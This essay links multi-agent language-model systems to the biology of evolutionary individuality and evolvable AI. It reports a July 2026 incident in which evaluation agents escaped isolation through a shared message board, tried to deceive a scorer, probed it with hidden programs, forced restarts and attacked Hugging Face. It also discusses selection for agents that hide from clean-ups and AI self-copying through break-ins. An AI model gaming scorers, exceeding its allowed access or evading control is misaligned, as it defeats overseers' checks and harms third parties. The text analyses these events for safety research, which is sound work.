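Since 2025, researchers have been applying these ideas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In many teams of these models, one model, the orchestrator, divides a job into parts and gives them to sub-agents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, considers the Agent Swarm of the Chinese company Moonshot AI the clearest public example of trained orchestration. Moonshot reported up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 model, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. Nobody has independently reproduced these figures. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer products in which many agents work in parallel, but their public documents don't show whether they train the coordination itself.

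According to Moonshot, training changes only the orchestrator of its swarm and leaves the sub-agents' weights fixed, so the swarm is not a team with a shared reward in the sense of OpenAI Five. The orchestrator is rewarded mainly for the quality of the final result. It also receives smaller rewards for starting sub-agents in parallel, because it otherwise tends to do everything itself, and for the subtasks they finish. Both of these fade out as training goes on. Fixing the sub-agents avoids much of the credit assignment problem, since only the orchestrator is learning. It also means that the reward never aligns the sub-agents with the team, and they follow the orchestrator's instructions because of their earlier training.

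A smaller system, ParaManager, has a similar design. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) defines the reward as the sum of four parts: a correct final answer, output in the required format, varied and parallel use of tools, and efficiency. Only the first is the purpose of the job. The other three, like the points for gold in Dota 2, help training but could also lead a system to pursue them for their own sake.

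Running sub-agents in parallel is useful only if it saves time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many sub-agents different orchestrators kept running at once and how much faster the work went than if the same steps had run one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. Moonshot rewarded Kimi K2.5 for parallelism during training, but the benchmark can't show whether that caused this result.

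Other groups do train several language models together. Zhang tagged 84 publications and systems by hand, and found 10 with a shared reward and 15 that mixed several kinds of reward. Most often, credit went to whole agents. Only two entries assigned it to single messages, and only one of those estimated what would have happened without the message. The collection is not a representative sample, but it suggests that teams of language models face the same problem as the gatherers with their apples. Zhang adds that it is often impossible to tell from a job's outcome whether starting another sub-agent was a good decision, because nobody sees how the job would have gone without it.

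### Organisation as well as alignment

Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022) argue in *Design for an Individual* that biologists have paid too much attention to aligned interests and too little to how parts are organised. They point out that the bacteria in a clonal colony have identical genes, yet few people would call the colony an organism. Planarian flatworms that reproduce by splitting can accumulate genetic differences among their cells, yet they develop and behave as single animals. Identical genes are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being an organism.

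They propose that a new individual needs relationships in which the right action for one part reverses depending on what another part does. For example, if one cell is a germ cell, the other should be a body cell, and vice versa. In this pattern, which logicians call "exclusive or", the result is good if exactly one of the two is a germ cell. No trait of a single part is good or bad in itself, so success depends on the combination. Kuba and colleagues' game for two agents has exactly this form, and so does the left-right task that VDN fails to solve.

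The parts must then differ in function without differing in reproductive success, or selection among them would destroy the combination. Watson, Levin and Buckley see two solutions. In fraternal transitions, parts have the same genes but respond to one another by taking different roles. In egalitarian transitions, parts have different genes but something synchronises their reproduction. In AI teams, shared weights with role labels correspond to the fraternal solution, and separate weights with a shared reward correspond to the egalitarian one.

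Their proposal for how such relationships arise comes from neural networks, which can learn useful connections when each connection changes according to local conditions, without any score for the network as a whole. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) had developed this comparison between learning and evolution in *Evolutionary Connectionism*. In a simulation by Daniel Power, species competed according to the rules of a Sudoku puzzle, so that two species standing for a 6 in the same row harmed each other. After each disturbance, the community settled into a new compromise, and selection on each species slowly strengthened the relationships in that compromise. Over time the community often found better solutions, sometimes to puzzles that people find very hard, although selection never acted on the community as a whole.

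But the community did not become an individual, because it never reproduced. Watson, Levin and Buckley acknowledge that no single model yet includes all the steps they propose. Their requirement also seems too strict for evolutionary individuals in general. Snowflake yeast clusters have almost no division of labour, yet selection changed the size at which they reproduce. The argument is more convincing as an explanation of how a cooperative group becomes an organism with specialised parts.

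A shared reward does not ensure that an AI team organises itself well. Early in training, OpenAI Five's heroes tended to stay together in one part of the map and fight whatever came, which earned points quickly but gave up resources elsewhere. The final team was more flexible. In a game against the champions, all five heroes sometimes attacked a building together, while at other times one or two stayed busy elsewhere. Each hero's network also received a summary of what the other four had processed. Unlike the species in Power's simulation, however, the heroes learned this organisation from a reward that already treated them as a team, so the researchers had supplied the higher level in advance, as the reeds do for bacterial mats.

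### What does the maximising?

During training, an algorithm keeps changing the weights in whatever direction seems to increase the reward, so the training process is literally a maximiser. The trained team, whose weights were fixed during the match with the champions, need not be one. It repeats what worked during training, which may not be what would bring the most reward now.

OpenAI's researchers found an example in Roshan, a powerful creature that a team can kill for a valuable prize. The heroes always lost to it early in training, so they would have learned never to go near it before they were strong enough to win. A team that worked out how to maximise its reward would have gone back once it could win. The researchers had to give Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that weak heroes sometimes won and learned that the fight could earn a reward.

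Assuming that OpenAI Five is trying to win predicts its play well in most situations. The team won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 public games, counting those its opponents abandoned. It is therefore an agent in the broad sense used by philosophers, at least within Dota 2. It isn't an evolutionary individual, because there was no population of teams that reproduced and passed on their differences. A mule is similar, since it is an agent but is usually sterile. Living things can also be agents when the process that shaped them is in the past. A honeybee colony acts on traits that past selection produced, and biologists still treat it as a maximising agent.

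The difference matters when members leave the team. A somatic cell of *Volvox* that leaves its colony dies without reproducing, but a copy of a neural network can run anywhere. How well it performs depends on what it learned to expect from its partners. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues studied agents that had learned the cooperative card game Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves. These agents played very well together but much worse with partners from a separate training run, because each run had produced its own conventions. Their interests were still aligned, since all players in Hanabi share one score. Moonshot's sub-agents should lose much less by working alone, because they are general-purpose models whose weights the swarm's training did not change. For the same reason, they don't meet West and colleagues' condition of mutual dependence.

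A member could also continue training alone, with a reward of its own. Watson, Levin and Buckley note that a network that has learned an "exclusive or" relationship can get stuck when it is retrained for another task, and they suggest that a similar effect, a form of entrenchment, keeps selection on parts from undoing a transition. OpenAI Five's history gives some reason to doubt that entrenchment would protect a team. Over ten months, the researchers made more than twenty changes to the network, its inputs and the game, and training continued each time without a lasting loss of skill. They also changed τ during training. If they had lowered it back to zero, the heroes would probably have learned to compete for gold again.

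## Populations of language-model agents: is the group an agent?

OpenAI Five's heroes became a team because training gave all five the same reward. Groups of language-model agents can also form without joint training. Each group consists of many running copies, often of a single model. Each copy has its own context, the text it can use at that moment, which includes its instructions and a record of its past actions. Copies with the same weights can therefore have different information and reach different conclusions. They influence one another through messages and shared files.

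In the broad sense of the word, the group is an agent if assuming that it pursues a goal helps to predict what it does. This test is hard to apply when the members are agents too. If a hundred copies all seek the same thing, an observer may mistake their similar goals for a single goal of the group.

### Societies and toolkits

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence grows by forming societies. They cite an earlier study of theirs in which reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced internal debates between different points of view without being trained to. Strengthening this pattern improved the models' accuracy. Evans and colleagues expect agents to split into copies, divide up a problem and recombine the results, with some copies starting groups of their own.

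They see the same pattern in history. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, but they consider the whole system to have been more intelligent than he was. They also expect roles to matter more than the agents that fill them, just as a court needs a judge but not any particular judge.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services with limited tasks, instead of a single agent with long-term goals. On this view, a large AI system combines models, ordinary software and stored data. People can assemble it for a job and replace any part, and each run of a model ends with its task, so the system need not contain any lasting, unified entity.

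The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Evans and colleagues also reject a single giant mind and compare the future of AI to a growing city. Their examples mostly concern what societies can do, and a system of grain accounts can be very capable without a goal. Drexler's point about lasting entities is relevant to goals, but turnover of members does not settle whether a group can have them. A honeybee worker lives a few weeks in summer, while her colony can last for years. A group of short-lived agents could likewise keep a goal if its organisation outlasted them.

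### Does the group predict its own future?

One sign of an integrated group is that the state of the whole group contains information about its future that no single member's state contains. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for this in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a game. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. Afterwards the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group.

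Agents that all behave the same way do badly at this game. If all ten always make the same guess, their guesses can add up only to multiples of ten. With a target of 303, they would swing between 300 and 310. They could win if seven agents guessed 30 and three guessed 31, but they have no way to discuss who does which.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Some agents received only the rules, others also received a persona with a name, occupation and personality, and the rest received a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. One of the measures was

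S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the mutual information of A and B, the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. S is positive when the group's present state gives more information about its next state than the sum of what each member gives separately.

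Three simplified examples show what the score can and cannot detect. In each, the agents choose between 0 and 1, with even odds.

| Group | Information from the whole | Total from the members | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents; V is whether their choices differ, and it stays the same next round | 1 bit | 0 bits | +1 |
| Two agents that never interact; each repeats its own choice, and V is the sum | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | +0.5 |
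| Ten copies that always choose alike and switch together every round | 1 bit | 10 bits | −9 |

Similarity alone does not raise the score (last row), but a positive score does not prove coordination either (second row), so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' histories in time, which kept each agent's habits but broke any alignment between agents.

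Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups beat their shuffled versions at the usual 5 per cent threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence for S comes from pooling the groups, where the result was highly significant in all three conditions. Two further measures used sets of three agents:

| | Rules only | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is S above zero across groups? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the evidence is weaker |
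| Do three agents together predict the group's next error? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the third agent add to what the best pair predicts? | Slightly | No | No |

A short instruction made the groups' behaviour more orderly, mostly because agents aligned with the same feedback rather than because of complex relationships among three or more of them. The instruction did not clearly help the groups win, since success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Across all the groups, success was more likely when agents both shared information and contributed different information, but neither was enough alone.

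*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents this experiment as a model for testing such claims. The experiment tests integration well, though so far on a single task. It does not test whether the group has goals, and Riedl notes that simple processes, such as the spread of a contagion, can also produce this kind of structure.

### Would the group act differently if its actions had different effects?

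*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a beaver building a dam is an agent because it would eventually do something else if its dams stopped holding water. A fallen tree may also dam a stream well, but it is not an agent because it would lie in the same place even if dams had no effect on water.

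Kenton and colleagues use influence diagrams, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes. These diagrams mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of the utilities. Researchers drawing such a diagram have often assumed where the agents are. Kenton and colleagues propose finding them from data, by seeing what changes when the effects of actions change.

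A group can pass this test because each of its members does. In Williams's herd of fleet deer, every deer would run less if running no longer saved it, so the herd would slow down too. To find a goal that belongs to the group, an experimenter has to separate what benefits the group from what benefits each member.

Suppose ten agents have separate jobs, and any of them can spend 60 minutes building a tool that all ten can use.

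| Time the tool saves each agent | Effect on the builder | Effect on the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Loses 50 minutes | Gains 40 minutes |
| 5 minutes | Loses 55 minutes | Loses 10 minutes |

Agents that care only about their own jobs won't build the tool in either case. A group that builds it in the first case but not in the second is responding to its own total. Besides a shared concern for the total, the group needs a way to settle who does the work. If ten identical agents all decide to help and each builds the same tool, they spend 600 minutes to save 100.

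### Can the group hold attitudes that its members reject?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents because they form judgements of their own. They start from the discursive dilemma. Three engineers must decide whether to close a bridge and agree to do so only if a beam has cracked and such a crack would be dangerous.

| | Has the beam cracked? | Would a crack be dangerous? | Close the bridge? |
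|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Third engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The group can avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and accepting the conclusion that follows from them. It will then close the bridge, although two of its three members think it should stay open.

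If there is a third condition, such as that no quick repair is possible, the group can reach a conclusion that no member holds. Suppose each engineer rejects a different condition. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so the group closes the bridge even though all three engineers disagree with closing it.

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem is general. No voting rule can treat all members alike, decide each question by applying the same rule to the votes on that question alone, and still give consistent and complete answers whatever consistent views the members hold. To stay consistent, a group has to give up one of these features. If it gives up deciding each question separately, its judgements can differ from those of its members.

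Copies of one model with identical contexts would probably agree on nearly everything, so they would seldom face the dilemma, but copies that have read different files could face it often. A group can also avoid the dilemma by letting one member decide everything. When an orchestrator gives orders to sub-agents, for example, the group's attitudes are the orchestrator's.

### The message board of July 2026

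In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board in a shared software store. In less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest account of their collaboration is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

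About 95 per cent of these agents ran on one internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own task, and many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The impossible tasks gave many agents the same problem. They soon had a way to work out the answers that would count as a pass, but they assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. If so, a general way to deceive the scorer would help them all. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days trying to get around one.

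Roles spread through the board along with this aim. The agent that started the board had asked for help with its task. About ten hours later, it gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger compute budget. To avoid "too many duplicate efforts", the newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of this work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

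The agents also developed rules to limit conflict. An agent could own a shared file, place a hold on changes to it or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent found that somebody had overwritten its files despite a hold, and another allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead. The rules resemble policing in an insect colony, but the agents had little power to punish those that ignored the rules.

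### Applying the tests

Nobody has published Riedl's measures for the board, so there is no direct evidence on whether the group predicted its own future better than its members did. But the group could learn things that no isolated member could. An agent stops running soon after it submits its work, so it can't see how the scorer treats that work. Some agents left behind small programs that reported to the board when the scorer ran. About half a dozen agents helped prepare one of these reports, which revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

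The best evidence that the group responded to the effects of its actions is its reaction to a failed experiment. One agent agreed to try to force its own computing environment to restart, and other agents hoped to make use of the restart. The agent never returned, so it could not learn from the result. Within minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat the attempt, and they became much more cautious.

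Several agents took such risks for what they called the collective, and one wrote, "We should obey collective." Many volunteers had little to lose because they assumed they had already spoiled their own chance of a pass. In Hamilton's terms, C was close to zero, so even slight concern for others could be enough to favor taking the risk. The agent that first proposed leaving programs behind for the scorer had more to lose, and it deleted its own shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. However, METR found no sign of agents trying to free-ride on others' work, and many shared discoveries that did not help their own tasks.

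The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence of a group goal. After one agent reported a first success, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour:

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
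| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the collective | 21 |

Most of the agents could expect the attack to help with their own tasks, so the sudden change of direction may have come from each agent pursuing its own task rather than from the group acting as a single agent. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and it warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

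METR's report describes no votes of the kind List and Pettit discuss for forming group attitudes. The closest equivalent is a veto procedure in which silence counts as consent, so the group can become committed to a plan that only one member has considered. Sometimes the agents used the procedure more carefully. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, another agent looked up how long the group had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected. Following precedent this way helps a group stay consistent over time, which List and Pettit require of a group agent.

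The board was therefore an agent only in some respects. We can predict its main projects well by assuming that it sought a way to deceive the scorer. But to predict whether a particular agent would take a risk, we also need to know what that agent stood to lose on its own task. Colonies of the ant *Formica exsecta* are similar, in that they are united in foraging but divided over how many males to raise.

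### Integration or similarity

Copies of one model can look coordinated because they respond alike to the same situation. Agents on the board often understood very cryptic messages at once, and METR suggests that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. They also invented some of the same things independently. Two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently did not know about the first. Hours later, a third agent examined a mailbox and deliberately copied the idea.

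Similarity and integration predict different results when an experimenter changes something about the group:

| Change | If the copies merely act alike | If the group is integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Block their messages | Each copy behaves much as before | Joint projects stop |
| Remove a coordinator | The others carry on | Work stalls until another agent takes the role |
| Change what the group gains but not what each member gains | No change | The group changes its behaviour |
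| Give each copy different information | Each acts on its own information | Decisions combine what several copies know |

OpenAI unintentionally ran something like the first experiment. Agents had been using improvised boards since May, and on 6 July the company switched to a new copy of the software store, which erased all the messages. Evaluations resumed the next day, and within 24 hours of the first recorded runs, agents were communicating again by a different method. Since no messages had survived, integration cannot explain why a board reappeared. OpenAI found that training had, in rare cases, rewarded collaboration through improvised channels, so the agents probably shared a habit of looking for one another.

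The agents' behaviour on the new board is harder to explain by similarity alone. Isolated copies would not all have turned to Hugging Face within hours of one agent's success, and could not have divided the attack into separate jobs. A shared habit seems to have brought the agents together, and they then organised themselves through messages.

The second experiment also happened by accident. Early on 12 July, all eleven of the agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack stopped running. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the reason is unclear, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time and the attack had not produced what the agents were looking for.

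This episode also bears on Drexler's claim that compound systems contain no lasting entity. The board weakened without its members, but it survived them. A later set of agents found it and adopted the practice of signing messages. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), the agents passed their efforts on to two later generations. The messages, conventions and unfinished projects outlasted all the agents that METR identified as coordinators. It is less certain that a goal also lasted, because later agents with impossible tasks would have had their own reasons to want the same things.

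A controlled version of the incident could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the same harmless but impossible tasks to three sets of copies, one without a board, one with a working board, and one with a board full of messages from an unrelated run. If the last two sets behaved alike, the messages would mainly have encouraged the agents to do what they were already inclined to do. If only the set with a working board divided up its work and changed course together, the exchange of information would have done more than encourage them. The experiment could not use the model behind most of the activity in July, because OpenAI has deactivated it, but it could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and is publicly available.

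## AI systems that are copied and selected, with or without humans

The message board of July 2026 outlasted its members, but no new boards inherited its conventions, so selection could not act on boards. AI models are much easier to copy, since anyone who has a model's files can duplicate it exactly. Selection can act on models only if they also meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction.

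Several parts of an AI system can meet these conditions separately:

| What people or programs copy | How the copies come to differ | What a copy inherits | Who usually selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Further training, or merging with another model's weights | Most of the weights | Developers, and users who choose what to download |
| A prompt (written instructions for the model) | People or other models rewrite it | Most of the text | Users, or a program that scores the results |
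| An agent program (code that lets a model use tools) | A model edits the code | The rest of the code | Researchers, through the tests they choose |
| An agent's saved notes and skills | The agent adds to them as it works | Whatever the agent saved | Whoever decides which agents keep running |

Running a thousand copies of one model is not evolution, because the copies have identical weights and each copy's context is normally lost when it stops. But an agent that starts with an earlier agent's saved notes inherits something the earlier agent acquired while running.

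Models whose weights anyone can download already form family trees. In 2025, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers had made many of these by training an existing model further. Related models resembled one another, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. If the changes had been random, siblings would have been less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would have changed separately. Developers must therefore often have changed models in the same direction.

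It is less clear what the individual would be. If users combine any prompt with any model, each part spreads separately, and a prompt can keep spreading after the model it came with disappears. If users copy a whole agent as a package, its parts spread or disappear together, as genes on one chromosome do.

### Copying and merging in software

Programs can evolve without anyone choosing which ones get copied. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long and could copy itself. Parasites 45 instructions long soon evolved. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead.

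In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without any program that could copy itself. Their simulation began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, some of which happened to be instructions. They repeatedly joined two strings at random, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. In many runs, strings that could copy themselves over their partners eventually appeared and took over, although the researchers had not rewarded copying. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes self-copying in such systems as an attractor, a state they tend to reach from many starting points.

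How programs copy themselves also affects what else can evolve. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) compares a system in which copying has to evolve with one in which it is built in. At every mutation rate tested, programs that solved a given task came from a wider variety of ancestors when copying had to evolve.

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli was already studying mergers in 1953, using rows of numbers in an early computer at Princeton. Each number copied itself to a cell as many places away as its own value, and other rules determined what happened when two numbers reached the same cell. Some groups of different numbers began to reproduce as wholes, and Barricelli called these groups symbioorganisms. By contrast, according to *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026), programs in Tierra and the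 later system Avida generally don't form lasting partnerships that become new kinds of entity.

In 2014, Heather Goldsby and colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* that Avida programs had evolved a division between germ and soma. They studied groups of programs that earned resources by performing computing tasks, some of which damaged the code of the program performing them. The groups evolved sterile members that did most of the damaging work, which protected the code passed to new groups. Michod's model of the volvocine algae leaves out this possible advantage of sterile cells. The researchers' software provided the scaffolding by letting groups reproduce from the start.

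These experiments provide little evidence about how easily large models could evolve by themselves, because a 64-byte string takes almost no time or memory to copy, while a large language model needs many gigabytes and expensive hardware to run.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and Szathmáry warned in *PNAS* that AI might soon undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract (reprinted by The Living Library) defines evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, as it did in Tierra.

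They think that even breeding AI could go wrong. People have bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't help an animal escape control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might. AI wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people to do harm. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, by passing on what it has learnt and designing its own improvements.

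The three researchers add that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million agents are copying themselves across the internet, and ten of them have a change that helps them hide. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary agents but only half of those that hide, and the survivors then multiply back to a million.

| Clean-ups so far | Share of agents that hide |
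|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 56% |

If each clean-up removed only 10 per cent of ordinary agents and 5 per cent of those that hide, hiding would take more than 200 rounds to become as common. Stronger measures therefore select faster for evasion unless they remove every agent. But the example assumes that some agents can already hide, and keeping the population small makes agents that hide less likely to arise.

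The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but denies that it is close. He and Simon Friederich had earlier argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI would be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry considers AI domesticated for now, because companies, regulators and customers favour obedient systems.

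The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks an agent program from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, this process raised the agents' score on a set of real programming problems from 20 to 50 per cent. Because the agents also get better at rewriting agents, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such systems are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, since the researchers chose the tests that determine which agents have descendants. He is right, although the researchers no longer design each change.

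Open-weight models are harder to classify because thousands of users can copy and alter them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that some users may select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters, even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry compares these users to the many people who bred dogs for different purposes. He thinks any harm would come from human intentions, and that the variety of goals makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish.

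But people can also select for something that nobody intended. Farmers who weed rice by hand, for example, have selected for barnyard grass that looks like rice. OpenAI did not intend the collaboration among its agents in July, but its training had occasionally rewarded such behaviour. Human control over selection therefore does not guarantee safe results.

### Does AI have a stake in its own spread?

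Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that today's AI has no interests of its own. A moth whose wing pattern deceives birds leaves more offspring, which spreads the genes for that pattern. But a language model's spread does not depend on whether it deceives users, and developers train against deception when they notice it. Boudry thinks apparent deception by AI is mostly imitation of human writing.

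This is a good argument against the claim that AI has already evolved to be selfish. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to be harmless, because a system can pursue a goal even when doing so doesn't help it reproduce. The agents on the message board spent days trying to deceive a scorer, although passing would not have produced any descendants. Boudry also notes that chess programs have become far stronger without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas many newer agents can run code and use the internet.

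Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses, a thousand tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, but ten million uses would produce about a thousand failures. Boudry answers that animal breeders also selected by visible traits, without understanding genetics. But a breeder's mistake usually begins in one litter, whereas a flaw in an AI model may affect millions of users at once.

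Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could allow evolution to begin.

They conclude that the possible harm is too serious to wait for certainty. Boudry replies that such precaution ignores the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology, such as nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the practical disagreement is mostly about what else to restrict. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central and complete human control over AI reproduction, which would be hard to combine with publishing weights for anyone to copy.

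Boudry expects that if an AI did go feral, there would be an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with other AI systems helping to hunt it down. That is plausible if the defenders keep up, but past viruses are limited evidence about programs that could redesign themselves.

### Measuring the ability to evolve

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, but point out that regulators need a way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. They propose checking for five properties, most of which correspond to Lewontin's conditions:

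| Property | Examples | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The system can start new copies by itself | Launching more agents | Reproduction |
| Changes persist | Saved prompts, memories or code | Inheritance |
| The system can change what it passes on | Rewriting, further training, merging | Variation |
| Some versions do better | Benchmarks, popularity, evasion of controls | Selection |
| The system can act on the outside world | Browsers, cloud computing, robots | Opportunities to spread |

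They would also require developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and models, so that investigators could trace a harmful change. Many of the thresholds they propose are bans, such as one on systems obtaining cloud computing by themselves.

A numerical threshold could be based, like the reproduction number of an infectious disease, on how many further copies each copy makes on average without human help. At 0.9, a thousand escaped copies would lead to about 9,000 more in total before dying out. At 1.1, each generation would be larger than the last, reaching about 117,000 copies after 50 generations. But an average of 0.9 would not be safe if the copies could get better at copying themselves, because one of them might get above 1 before the rest died out. A safe limit would have to be well below 1, and testers would have to measure inherited changes as well as the number of copies.

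### Merger or replacement

Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could bring a new major transition in which AI will "replace or at least dominate humans". If AI lineages outcompeted and replaced people, they would form a new population of evolutionary individuals, but this would not be a transition in individuality because people would not become parts of anything larger.

The warning fits better with the other kind of event on Szathmáry's list, a new way of passing on information. Inheritance through computer files could change evolution enormously without a merger. Domination by AI is harder to classify. An AI that controlled how people lived but not how they reproduced would be part of their environment, but if it also controlled their reproduction, humans and AI might become unequal partners in a larger individual.

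### Are human societies already individuals?

Some researchers think people already belong to a higher-level individual, or are becoming part of one. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in 2021 that humans are undergoing a transition from genetic individuals to cultural groups. They say cultural inheritance is becoming more important than genes because culture adapts faster and solves many problems before genetic evolution can. Glasses, for example, reduce the disadvantage of poor eyesight. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Claes Andersson and Tamás Czárán that a closed group of people and its culture formed a higher-level individual, which they call a "sociont", more than 500,000 years ago and perhaps as early as two million years ago.

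West and colleagues disagree, because human groups meet neither of their conditions. Rainey adds that societies do not produce daughter societies the way beehives produce new colonies. He compares one society expanding and displacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

Ancient Greek cities are a partial exception, because they founded colonies that kept their gods, calendar and dialect. But people could move between cities and have children there, and ideas spread between societies that had no common parent. Waring and Wood show how much people depend on culture, but mutual dependence in the two-part test means dependence within a particular group. Someone who emigrates usually still needs a society, but no longer needs the one they left.

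Rainey also considers what it would take to turn human groups into individuals. A government could assign people to groups, forbid marriage between groups, split each group that met some target, and eliminate those that failed. Even then, daughter groups might not resemble their parent groups, because each would contain a different mixture of people. The arrangement would also need constant enforcement, because people would gain by breaking rules that disadvantaged them. Rainey therefore thinks such a transition is very unlikely.

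### Three ways for AI to affect human evolution

Rainey considers a transition that unites people with AI far more feasible. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, he proposes that a lineage can generate a new component itself and later incorporate it into its own reproduction. He calls this an autogenic transition. Unlike the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the component does not start as a separate lineage. Rainey describes three ways in which AI could affect human evolution:

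| Role of AI | How the AI continues | Could the human–AI pair reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure that influences which people have more children | Developers keep updating it | No |
| A separate lineage that forms partnerships with people | It makes copies that vary and compete | Yes, if the same lineages stay together |
| Something children inherit from their parents | Families copy it for each child | Yes |

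A medical system or dating service could be infrastructure of this kind. It might influence who has children for generations, but neither it nor its combination with any particular user would have offspring. Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only together with a particular AI system.

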